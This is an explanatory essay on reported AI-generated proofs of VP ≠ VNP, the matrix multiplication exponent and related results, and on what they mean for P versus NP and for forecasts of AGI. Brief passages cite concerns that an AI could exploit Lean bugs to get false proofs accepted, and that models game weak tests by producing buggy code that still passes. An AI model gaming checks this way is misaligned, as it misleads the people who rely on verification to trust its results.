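Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bounds as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) gates for Anthropic's proof and exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)) for OpenAI's, over all fields of characteristic other than 2. If the positive constant hidden by the Ω is 1 and the logarithm is natural, Anthropic's bound is n^((log n)^(1/3)) and OpenAI's is n^((log n)^(1/4)). These exponents grow without limit, so both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, which is all that separating VP from VNP required. Under the same assumptions, Anthropic's bound passes n^10 only when n is about 10^434, and OpenAI's only when n is about 10^4,343. The best known circuits have about 2^n gates, so the true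 size could be anywhere in a huge range.

Anthropic's paper contains a similar bound for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial, which adds up one product for each round trip that visits every point of a network once. According to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*, this bound holds over every field. The polynomial is complete for VNP even in characteristic 2, where the permanent is easy to compute, so the separation covers those fields too. kv.by also reports that the bounds hold for circuits that only approximate the polynomials. In algebraic complexity, this usually means circuits whose output approaches the polynomial as a parameter shrinks to 0.

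One consequence is that writing the n×n permanent as an m×m determinant requires m to grow faster than any fixed power of n, which is what geometric complexity theory set out to prove. In 2004, Mignon and Ressayre showed that m must be at least n^2/2. If the new bounds also cover approximation, they settle the version of the problem used in Mulmuley and Sohoni's program, which includes limits of determinants.

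Baur and Strassen proved in 1983 that certain simple polynomials in n variables need about n log n gates in unrestricted arithmetic circuits, and for decades nobody did better. Any polynomial of degree n with small circuits also has a circuit of a certain regular form with only four layers of gates and at most n^(C√n) gates in total, for some constant C. By 2014 researchers had shown that some explicit polynomials need n^(c√n) gates in this form, for a smaller constant c. Proving this for the permanent with a c that grows without limit would have established Valiant's conjecture. But the same methods gave similar bounds for polynomials in VP, so they could not separate easy polynomials from hard ones. Someone who judged the distance by the gap between c and C would have thought for more than a decade that a proof was close.

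The November proofs seem to use a different method. Aaronson, who stressed how little he understood so far, describes a "highly nontrivial" compression or shortening step, followed by diagonalization. This resembles the proof of the lower bound for 3-SAT algorithms with very little memory, which assumes a fast algorithm exists and uses it to shorten longer computations until they contradict a hierarchy theorem. He doesn't say how the compression works, so the resemblance may be superficial. He thinks the two papers use similar techniques, while РБК-Україна reports that the approaches and some parts of the proofs differ.

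Diagonalization is probably also why the natural proofs barrier is no obstacle here, since a diagonal argument constructs one object that disagrees with every small circuit. The barrier was already weaker for arithmetic circuits, because the best candidates for pseudorandom functions work on bits and there is less evidence for pseudorandom polynomials. Aaronson expects there is also an explanation for how the proofs avoid an algebraic version of relativization, but he does not know what it is. The first commenter on his post asked whether such a barrier exists at all.

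### What machines and people have checked

Both companies published their proofs in Lean. Anthropic's paper is about 70 pages long and names an internal Claude research model as its author. kv.by reports that the Lean version has about 73,000 lines, and Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independently written checkers accepted it.

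The extra checkers matter because Lean has had faults. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that past bugs in Lean's core allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses. A false proof would now have to get past three separate programs. But all three check the same formal statement, so they can't detect a wrong definition. That risk is smaller here than in the refutation of ETH, because defining a circuit, its size and the permanent is much simpler than defining running time on a computer.

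NDTV quotes Anthropic's documentation: "No human mathematician has checked the proof." Aaronson assumes that a proof released by either company is correct unless he learns otherwise. On 20 November he noted that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. This record is good but short, and few people have had time to look for mistakes in the definitions.

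Researchers can learn very little from a correct proof until somebody explains it. On the day of the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a linear-time algorithm that uses no random numbers and finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point of a network. They wrote that an OpenAI model had generated the main ideas, which they had verified and then simplified. The VP ≠ VNP proofs need the same kind of work before researchers can know whether the compression step could help with P ≠ NP.

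### Why P versus NP remains open

An arithmetic circuit for the permanent must produce the right polynomial, so it must give the right answer even when the entries are numbers like 1/2 or √2. A Boolean circuit only has to be right on bits, where different polynomials can agree, as x and x^2 do when x is 0 or 1. It can also use individual binary digits of a number, which an arithmetic circuit cannot easily isolate. The new bounds don't rule out a fast Boolean method that uses these advantages.

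Even a proof that no Boolean algorithm computes the permanent quickly wouldn't prove that P ≠ NP. Computing the permanent is a counting problem, while problems in NP are about whether something exists, and counting can be much harder. Edmonds's matching algorithm quickly decides whether all the workers can have different jobs that they are qualified for, although counting the ways to assign them is #P-complete. No one has ruled out that SAT is similar, with a fast algorithm for deciding whether a formula is satisfiable but none for counting its satisfying assignments.

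There is a known implication in the other direction. Peter Bürgisser showed in 2000 that if VP equaled VNP, every problem in NP would have polynomial-size Boolean circuits. A proof that SAT has no such circuits would therefore have proved Valiant's conjecture too. In outline, his argument turns a small arithmetic circuit for the permanent into a Boolean circuit for SAT:

1. The arithmetic circuit may contain constants that a Boolean circuit can't store, such as arbitrary complex numbers. The statement that the circuit computes the permanent is a system of polynomial equations in these constants. Since the system has a complex solution, it also has solutions modulo many primes of manageable length.
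2. A Boolean circuit can do the same arithmetic modulo one of these primes, which gives it the permanent modulo that prime.
3. By Valiant's theorem, it can then count the satisfying assignments of a formula modulo the prime. If the formula is satisfiable, adding suitable random conditions often leaves exactly one satisfying assignment, and 1 is not 0 modulo any prime. So a nonzero count shows that the formula is satisfiable.

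Bürgisser's theorem needs no unproven assumption for finite fields. For the complex numbers, the claim about primes in step 1 relies on the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's models had proved this hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. If the proof is correct, the theorem holds for the complex numbers without that assumption.

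SAT could thus lack small circuits only if VP ≠ VNP, and the same theorem explains why theorists already believed that VP ≠ VNP. P ≠ NP does not strictly require VP ≠ VNP. If SAT had small circuits that no single algorithm could produce, P and NP could differ even with VP = VNP.

Because the proof uses diagonalization, the result is more relevant to P ≠ NP than a purely geometric proof would have been. When diagonalization failed on P versus NP in the 1970s, it lacked a way to shorten long computations. The new compression step provides one, but it is not yet known whether that step relies on properties of polynomials that Boolean circuits do not share.

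### The exponent of matrix multiplication

On 24 November OpenAI released nine more papers, including one that claims to settle how fast matrices can be multiplied. The exponent ω is the smallest number such that, for every ε > 0, n^(ω + ε) arithmetic operations are enough to multiply two large n×n matrices. The school method takes about n^3 operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Larger matrices can be split into 2×2 blocks and the method repeated for each product of blocks, which saves an eighth of the multiplications at every level. For n = 1,024 there are ten levels, so the number of multiplications falls from 8^10, or about 1.07 billion, to 7^10, or about 282 million. Strassen's method shows that ω is at most log 7/log 2, or about 2.81.

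OpenAI's October release had lowered the upper bound on ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, to 9/4. The new paper claims a matching lower bound, which would make ω exactly 9/4. Ignoring constants, multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices would then take about 6 million operations. Root.cz reports that the main claim has a Lean version.

Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was more surprised by the lower bound than by the value. He had never expected proving any lower bound above 2 on the exponent to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. The two matrices have 2n^2 entries, so a bound of about n^2 is trivial. A proof that the exponent is above 2 must show that the work exceeds the size of the input by a fixed power. Until the day before, no proof for unrestricted arithmetic circuits had come close to that for any explicit polynomial. As with SAT, the proof must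 also rule out every clever shortcut, and the history of matrix multiplication consists largely of people finding new ones.

In one respect, proving a lower bound for matrix multiplication looks harder than proving one for the permanent. The permanent is complete for VNP, so a lower bound for any polynomial in that class, including the artificial ones that diagonalization can produce, carries over to it. Matrix multiplication is an easy problem without a large class of harder ones that reduce to it, so OpenAI's proof probably needed a different idea. According to Root.cz, many of the new results come from a shared framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are multidimensional tables of numbers. Aaronson doesn't mention this, but if Root.cz is right, the methods may be more specific to algebra than the word "diagonalization" suggests.

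Another of the papers is about the Fourier transform, which splits a signal of N values into frequencies. Since the 1960s the standard method had taken about N log N steps. OpenAI claims a faster method and a matching lower bound, which together put the number of gates needed at N(log N)^(1/2 + o(1)). The lower bound applies to circuits whose gates only add numbers and multiply them by constants, so, like the others, it implies little about general Boolean circuits.

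Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that ω was 2, and in November they turned out to have underestimated how hard matrix multiplication was. A month earlier, experts had turned out to have overestimated how hard 3-SAT was. Both beliefs rested partly on what people had failed to find or expected to find, and so does the case for P ≠ NP.

### Whether P ≠ NP, and when

The physicist Daniel Harlow asked Aaronson whether the proof of VP ≠ VNP made him more confident that P ≠ NP. Aaronson had lowered his probability from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH, and he now raised it to 96%. In odds, his estimate fell from about 32:1 to 19:1 and then rose to 24:1.

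These changes are small but reasonable. If he had reacted only to the news that ETH was false, raising his estimate for P = NP from 3% to 5% would imply that he had given ETH just a 40% chance of being true. Either he already had strong doubts about ETH, or he took the new algorithm's tiny saving as evidence that SAT is still very hard. The later increase makes sense because VP = VNP, which would have given SAT small circuits, had been ruled out. He had probably never considered VP = VNP likely, so ruling it out couldn't change his estimate much.

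Aaronson's view of when a proof might come changed far more. In the 2019 poll he could not choose between decades, centuries and millennia. On 24 November he wondered whether a proof would arrive the next day, the next month or in a year, and said nobody knew. A day later, after the matrix multiplication result, he wrote that he felt for the first time that someone would prove P ≠ NP before long. He gave no date or probability. This feeling is about how hard the proof is, so it is compatible with his having become slightly less sure since September that P ≠ NP is true.

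In June, Fortnow gave reasons for expecting no proof in his lifetime, and the new bounds in November weakened two of them. One was that research had stalled even on much weaker models of computation, which is no longer true of arithmetic circuits. The other was that a proof must exclude even algorithms that make no sense to us. The new bounds exclude every small arithmetic circuit for the permanent, however strange. Unlike the models his readers had cited, arithmetic circuits count computation steps. His point that we have no good way to handle arbitrary Boolean algorithms except by simulating them still stands.

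Fortnow had also separated the formal conjecture from its practical side. In June he wrote on the blog *Computational Complexity* that AI had brought most of the benefits of P = NP while encryption remained unbreakable, a situation he calls Optiland. The blog published *Another Step Towards Optiland* on 4 November (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026). One could expect the trend towards Optiland to continue without believing that a proof of P ≠ NP is any closer.

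Researchers quoted by РБК-Україна were more restrained than Aaronson. Tom Gur of Cambridge called the progress unprecedented, with decades of work apparently done in days, but said the community needs time to study the proofs and find out where else the methods apply. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks the results may bring a solution to P versus NP closer, but that solving it will probably take new approaches. Ben Livshits of Imperial College London said the speed raises wider questions about the future of theoretical computer science. On 24 November Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that he had never expected to see anything like the company's latest result in his lifetime. He has an obvious interest in OpenAI's reputation, but Aaronson, who doesn't need to promote the result, was just as surprised.

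In the AFP interview that The Standard published in October, before these proofs, Impagliazzo had already said that he had no idea what research would be like in a year. On 19 November someone at a dinner asked Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was still several years away. He replied that one shouldn't be sure of such things any more, and Alpöge's announcement came the next morning.

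The constant rates in earlier forecasts no longer fit recent results. Hisano and Sornette listed 84 open conjectures. If each had a 1% chance of being resolved per year, about one would be resolved every 14 months. Between 20 and 24 November, AI systems produced machine-checked proofs for the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, Valiant's conjecture and the value of ω. These results don't give a new rate for P versus NP, because the first problems solved are likely to be those that best suit the new systems, and the remaining ones may be harder for them than their age suggests.

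Attempts on P versus NP are also likely to be far more intensive than before. Aaronson writes that AI companies have noticed that a proof might be possible, and the mathematician Pace Nielsen told him about a website where people contribute money and AI agents to search for one. A month without success is therefore more informative than it was in 1990. Suppose someone assigns a 50% probability to current systems having a 30% chance of finding a proof each month, and 50% to their being unable to find one at all. After six months without a proof, the first probability would fall to about 11%, provided that the companies publish what they find.

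### The position in early December

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026. Eurasia Review reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed it as unsolved, and Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists still believed P ≠ NP. Nobody had publicly demonstrated an AI system that could break widely used modern encryption.

Aaronson had heard rumours from several sources that AI companies were holding back major discoveries in cryptography. He was "virtually certain" that they were, but much less sure what the discoveries were.

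Forecasters now have to specify more carefully whether they mean a proof's release, its acceptance, or its recognition by the Clay Institute. A company could release a Lean-checked proof any day, and people might accept it within hours. The Clay Institute requires publication and then a wait of at least two years, so it could not recognize a proof released in December 2026 before December 2028.

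## The comparison with the difficulty of artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Forecasts of when someone will build one vary about as widely as forecasts of when someone will settle P versus NP. Some people think this is because both goals need ideas that nobody has had yet. Since nobody knows how many ideas are missing, we can't use past effort or experts' confidence to estimate how much work remains.

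People seem to compare the difficulty of P versus NP with that of artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly in informal online discussions. The closest published research is AI Impacts' study of old conjectures, which used mathematics as a rough guide to open theoretical problems in AI. In August 2010, while people were reading Deolalikar's claimed proof, commenters on one forum argued about which goal was harder. Some thought it was P versus NP, because human brains show that general intelligence is possible, while nothing shows that a proof of P ≠ NP exists. Others put AGI among the mathematical problems that people call hopeless. By the commenters' account, a complexity theorist and an AI researcher each guessed that his own problem was the easier one, and neither could point to a measurement that would settle the question.

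### What past failure can tell us

The claim about past effort is slightly too strong. Suppose that a problem needs a certain number of new ideas, that researchers find one every 20 years on average, and that nobody can tell which ideas were necessary until the solution is complete. If P versus NP had needed only one idea, it would have had about a 6% chance of staying open for 55 years. If it needs ten, that chance was over 99.9%, and if it needs 100, it was even higher. The 55 years without a solution are therefore good evidence that the problem needs more than one idea, but they don't help us tell whether it needs ten or 100. The expected wait is about 145 more years if it needs ten and more than 1,900 if it needs 100.

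Early predictions about AGI were similarly confident. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) quote Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who announced in 1957 that machines could already think, learn and create. He expected them to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". Like Sipser when he bet his ounce of gold, Simon was working in a young field and had seen quick progress. His failed forecast shows that AGI was harder than he thought, but we can't use it to estimate how much harder.

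### Where the two goals differ

A human brain is a working example of general intelligence, which shows that it is possible. There is no such assurance that P ≠ NP can be proved. The statement might be false, the usual axioms might not decide it, or its shortest proof might be too long for anyone to find.

The human example doesn't tell us how hard general intelligence is to build. Evolution might produce it on only one planet in a billion billion, and anyone asking the question would still live on a planet where it had. Octopuses and ravens make the most extreme version of this less plausible, because they became clever on branches of the tree of life far from ours. A better reply is that every child grows a brain from a few tens of thousands of genes and the cells that read them, so a fairly compact set of instructions now works reliably, whatever the odds were of it evolving.

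*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible, not merely distant, because building it would require models of systems that mathematics can't adequately model. It also rejects the usual answer, that brains are physical systems and computers can in principle compute whatever a physical system does. This thesis is philosophical, and nobody has proved it in the way that Baker, Gill and Solovay proved their theorem about oracles. But people who reject it still have to show that AGI is possible in practice as well as in principle. Levin's universal search shows how large that gap can be, since it would be useless in practice even if P = NP.

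Progress towards AGI is easier to measure than progress towards a proof that P ≠ NP. We could list a thousand tasks that people do at work, test a system on all of them every few months, and count the successes. No such count exists for P ≠ NP, where a proof with one serious gap may be worth nothing. But the count measures the distance to AGI only if the remaining tasks resemble the ones already done. If a system went from 400 tasks to 800 in two years, a straight line would reach 1,000 a year later, but that forecast is useless if the last 200 all require something the system can't do at all, such as learning a new job over several months. The bounds for four-layer arithmetic circuits misled people in this way for more than a decade.

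Sceptics also doubt the counts themselves. Van Rooij and colleagues write that AI systems often look human-like in loose tests but not in rigorous ones. *Why machines will still not rule the world* uses recent audits of testing methods to make a similar point.

Money and computing power have helped AI for years, since larger systems trained on more data usually perform better. They used to do little for P versus NP, where the main expense was a theorist's salary. This difference became much smaller in 2026. About a week after the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Amnon Shashua, the founder of Mobileye and the AI start-up doubleAI, told the Israeli business newspaper Globes that an AI system can try millions of approaches to one mathematical problem and work on it for a week without a break. Companies can now buy attempts at a proof much as they buy training runs, although a million attempts may still miss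 an idea the system cannot reach.

The clearest difference is that success would be easier to recognise for P versus NP. The definitions in Cook's description specify what someone has to prove, and a program can check a formal proof step by step. Sipser and Adleman had no trouble settling their bet, but two people who bet on AGI could argue for years about who had won because they may define it differently. For van Rooij and colleagues, general intelligence includes playing chess, working out why an angry opponent has left the room, and later using the episode in a novel. An employer might call a system AGI if it could do any office job.

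Even in mathematics, people can recognise an answer without understanding it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Clay problem that asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. A similar proof of P ≠ NP would settle every bet about when the problem would be solved, but theorists would still be asking why SAT is hard.

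These differences don't refute the argument about missing ideas. Its weak point is the assumption that ideas are missing. For P versus NP, the barriers show that whole families of methods can't succeed (in the case of natural proofs, under an assumption about cryptography), so a proof has to use a different method. Nobody has proved a comparable limit on the methods of current AI research.

If those methods lack something essential, the analogy is good. Test scores could keep rising until the systems faced tasks that need the missing idea, and no one could predict this from the scores or from researchers' optimism. If nothing is missing, the remaining work is collecting data, building data centres and fixing faults. People can roughly extrapolate spending and performance, so the record of P versus NP would be a poor guide to AGI. Anyone using the analogy therefore needs a reason to think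 that current methods will fail, which complexity theory might provide.

### An attempted proof that AGI is out of reach

van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that building a human-like AI by machine learning is intractable. One of the six, Antonina Kolokolova, had also worked on the axioms that capture algebrizing proofs.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She has as many error-free records as she wants of how people behave in various situations, and she may use any learning method, including methods not yet invented. The paper also assumes, for the sake of argument, that human thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find one.

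A situation is a string of n bits and a behaviour is a string of m bits. In each situation, some behaviours count as human-like. The program may not exceed a given length K, and its chance of choosing a human-like behaviour must be higher than that of random guessing by at least 1/n^d, for some fixed d. This is a very low standard. If 16 of 1,024 behaviours are human-like, random guessing succeeds about 1.56% of the time. With n = 100 and d = 2, the program needs to succeed only about 1.57% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's method may fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too quickly as n grows.

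They call their result the Ingenia Theorem. It says that no method can do this in polynomial time. The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. In Perfect-vs-Chance we receive random strings x, each labelled with a bit y. We also have a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin. For n = 100 and one choice of the constant in the definition, "noticeably better" means more than about 50.1% correct. The authors rely on a theorem of Shuichi Hirahara from 2022, from which it follows that telling these cases apart is NP-hard.
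2. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Give it the labelled strings, with x as the situation and y as the behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new strings. Since the method may fail, repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin, the labels are predictable. If it doesn't, they almost certainly aren't. Dr. Ingenia's method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly.

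Hirahara's theorem comes from meta-complexity, and his paper also deals with a version of the Minimum Circuit Size Problem. So this argument about AGI grew out of the same research into how hard it is to recognise hard functions.

The argument also assumes that P ≠ NP, because NP-hardness rules out fast algorithms only if that is true. Since the reduction uses random samples, the argument needs the slightly stronger assumption that fast randomized algorithms can't solve NP-hard problems either. Even then, the theorem rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. An algorithm that takes n^(log log n) steps isn't polynomial, but when n is a million, it takes only about n^4.3 steps (using base-2 logarithms). NP-hardness alone therefore doesn't establish the paper's claim that realistic cases would require "astronomical" resources.

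The paper concludes that any AI system built within the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that existing systems are "decoys". If the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would be the barrier required for the analogy with P versus NP.

### The step in dispute

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof fails at the step where Dr. Ingenia's method is applied to the labelled strings. The method only has to work on records of human behaviour, but the labelled strings can come from any process that a computer can sample quickly. The proof needs the method to work on those strings too, which the definition of human behaviour does not imply.

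One could repair the logic by requiring the method to work on every such process. The theorem would then be that examples alone don't always let us learn a function efficiently, even when the function is easy to compute, which is no longer a claim about human behaviour. Guerzhoy calls this result well known and cites a 1984 paper by Valiant.

Guerzhoy supports the objection by arguing that the same proof would rule out tasks computers can already learn. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labelled by what they show. If we replace human behaviour with ImageNet labels, every step of the proof stays the same, so it would also show that no computer can feasibly learn to label these photographs, yet researchers trained one to do so in 2012. The same steps would even rule out learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Guerzhoy compares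 the mistake to calling a particular formula hard because SAT is NP-complete, when the formula might be an instance of 2-SAT, which is easy to solve.

van Rooij and colleagues say that their ideal conditions make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than the real one, which would make their result a lower bound on the real difficulty. Perfect data does make the task easier. But replacing human behaviour with an arbitrary process may make it much harder, and unless somebody shows that it doesn't, the result isn't a lower bound on anything an engineer has to do.

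A defender could reply that people can follow any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes processes that nobody can learn from examples. Guerzhoy considers this and finds several difficulties:

- If the records include what people write down along the way, learning may become much easier.
- If the records leave it out, the task may become unnatural. Nobody could learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key as long as the message, but this has no bearing on whether a machine can think.
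- People may mostly follow algorithms that others have already published as code, and the code could be in the training data too.

Some learning methods also have a design that helps them learn from certain kinds of data. A convolutional network, the type that succeeded on ImageNet, applies the same small pattern detectors everywhere in a picture, which suits photographs because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Some method may have a comparable advantage in learning human behaviour. A proof would have to define human behaviour precisely enough to rule this out, and nobody has such a definition.

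Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the theorem as a claim about AGI. He doesn't claim that AGI is easy, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues are more convincing when they say that anyone who calls AGI inevitable should show that a feasible way of finding it exists, and a working brain doesn't show that.

Even if someone repairs the proof, the theorem would still be limited because it concerns human-like behaviour, while many definitions of AGI concern the work a system can do. Shashua said that the mathematical tools Claude chose for VP ≠ VNP would never have occurred to a human mathematician. Under the paper's formal definition, a proof that no human would write could count as a failure.

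### Hard problems and capable machines

Other writers have used complexity theory to argue that AI will have little effect even if someone builds it. The technology writer Ramez Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows with the square of its level. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only √2 (about 1.41) times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as the AI itself.

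Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, answers that this AI could copy itself to get an equally intelligent successor. His broader objection is that hardness theorems usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, which people and machines rarely need. Proving that a round trip through 24,978 Swedish towns was the shortest possible took years of computer time, but by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. SAT solvers also often handle very large formulas. For one planning problem that Gwern cites, a program took 14.5 seconds to solve a formula with almost 20 million variables and 70 million clauses, not counting the time to translate the problem into a formula.

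A machine can also avoid a hard problem by changing it. For example, a warehouse robot with poor vision can follow markers on the floor. In competition, a small advantage is often enough to win. If a chess program wins 94% of its games against the world's best player, with no draws, it wins 99.8% of five-game matches.

Gwern quotes Aaronson, who wrote that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit human brains as much as computers. Machines could defeat us without solving every NP problem if their "imperfect heuristics" were better than ours. Fortnow made a similar point on Computational Complexity, describing Optiland, where AI brings most of the benefits of P = NP.

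This argument is about what AI systems could do, so it gives no estimate of how hard AGI is to build. It shares with Guerzhoy's reply the point that a theorem about the hardest cases implies little about a particular case, such as the human mind or the daily work of a shipping company. Complexity theory has therefore not shown that AGI is far away, but this is not evidence that AGI is close.

### Forecasts of AGI in late 2026

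Published views on artificial general intelligence in the autumn of 2026 ranged from "never" to "soon". In October, *Why machines will still not rule the world* maintained that no machine would match human general intelligence. In late November, Globes reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, saw the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as a historic turning point. He thought AI systems were close to surpassing people in almost every field, including scientific research, and would soon improve themselves at a rate hard for people to understand or control.

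Shashua took a position between these. Asked about science rather than all intellectual work, he said that physics, chemistry and biology had not yet had the breakthrough that mathematics had. He couldn't estimate when it would come, and said it might take years or only two months.

Different definitions don't explain much of this disagreement. Surpassing people in almost every field is harder than matching them, so it should happen later. Yet Wang expected the harder goal to be reached soon, while the essay rules out even the easier one. The disagreement is about what current methods can do. A shared definition would make it possible to tell who was right, but it probably wouldn't bring the forecasts much closer.

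Respondents to Gasarch's polls on P versus NP were all asked about the same precisely defined problem. Most agreed that P ≠ NP, but they still disagreed widely about when the problem would be solved. AGI forecasters disagree about the date and also about whether AGI is possible.

Wang and Shashua also have a commercial interest in the question, unlike a theorist who told Gasarch "2060." Wang works for a company that builds AI. Shashua's start-up has raised more than $220 million and sells software for improving code. He says that its agents work differently from those of the AI giants, so he has something to gain from the view that the giants' methods are weak outside mathematics. Both men may still be right, but a survey of such opinions would reflect commercial interests as well as knowledge.

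None of these statements includes a probability, and only Shashua's includes a length of time. His range of two months to several years is on a much shorter scale than Aaronson's answer to the 2019 poll, but both men were unsure of the order of magnitude.

### When machines do the proving

Until 2026, one could forecast the arrival of AGI and the resolution of P versus NP separately. AI systems now prove theorems like VP ≠ VNP, so the date of a proof of P ≠ NP depends partly on how fast those systems improve.

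Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI systems will become far better at mathematics within five years. They put the chance of a proof of P ≠ NP in that time at 40% if this happens and 5% if it doesn't, so their overall estimate is 22.5%. If news about AI then leads them to raise the 50% to 80%, their estimate for a proof rises to 33%, although nobody has learned anything new about circuits or SAT.

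Resolving P versus NP takes mathematical ability, so a system that can't run a shop or write a good novel might still find a proof before AGI exists. AGI wouldn't guarantee a proof either, because a system that could do everything people can do might fail on the problem just as people have for 55 years. One advantage is that its owners could copy it. A thousand copies of a system as good as a strong theorist would do a thousand theorist-years of work every year, but if they all had the same blind spots, most of that work might be repetition.

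Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) points out that a practical method based on P = NP could transform how AI systems are designed and trained. Suppose we have a large set of examples and ask whether some program of at most K bits reproduces them all within a given time limit. This is an NP problem, because the program is the certificate. With a fast algorithm for SAT, we could find the shortest such program, and a short program that fits many examples usually predicts new ones well. Dr. Ingenia's task would become feasible, and the assumption behind the Ingenia Theorem would fail.

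A proof of P ≠ NP would have no such effect, since AI engineers already work without a fast algorithm for SAT. Other results from the same research might matter more. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, and Root.cz suggests that OpenAI's faster multiplication method could greatly affect the cost of training and running AI. This depends on whether anyone can make the method efficient on real hardware. If someone does, AI and mathematics will have sped up each other's progress, and a forecaster who misjudges one will probably misjudge the other in the same direction.

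### Are mathematical proofs evidence about AGI?

Wang thinks so. Aaronson was less sure how far the change would spread. According to Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH*T* (2026), he wrote in November that the past week was very much how he had always imagined the start of a singularity, a runaway improvement of AI. He hoped it would "merely" be a singularity for hard mathematical problems.

Aaronson's example of the pace was a preprint by Yupan Liu on quantum interactive proofs, in which a prover and a verifier exchange quantum messages. Liu proved, with help from AI, that two messages are as powerful as any polynomial number. Aaronson thought this would have been one of the year's top results in complexity theory in 2025, but in November 2026 he had to remind himself that it had happened.

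Such results could be evidence about AGI because research mathematics seemed to require planning, originality and long chains of reasoning, which people also use in other work. Anyone who thought only a general intelligence could prove Valiant's conjecture now has to change their mind about either how general these systems are or what mathematics requires. Chess and Go once raised the same question, but the programs that beat every human player turned out to have no wider abilities.

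Shashua gives a reason why mathematics might be another such case. A system can take risks there because a checker like Lean will reject its failures. Where no complete check exists, he says, models stay cautious or exploit weaknesses in the test, producing code that passes its tests but is full of bugs. He adds that no algorithm can decide whether two pieces of code always do the same thing, which follows from Turing's halting theorem.

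But this doesn't separate software from mathematics as sharply as he suggests. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary mathematical statement has a proof either. Lean works because it only checks proofs it is given, and it can also check a programmer's proof that a program meets its specification. The harder cases are tasks that nobody can specify precisely, such as running a school, or tasks that need slow experiments, such as testing a drug.

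The proofs of November 2026 do little to decide between these views, because success in mathematics is likely under both. Suppose someone gives equal odds to a broad view, that current methods lead to general ability, and a narrow view, that they work well only where a computer can check the answers. If the proofs were 90% likely under the broad view and 60% likely under the narrow one, they raise the probability of the broad view from 50% to 60%. A year of reliable discoveries by AI systems in experimental biology would be much stronger evidence. If such a year is 50% likely under the broad view and 5% likely under the narrow one, it would raise the probability of the broad view from 60% to about 94%.
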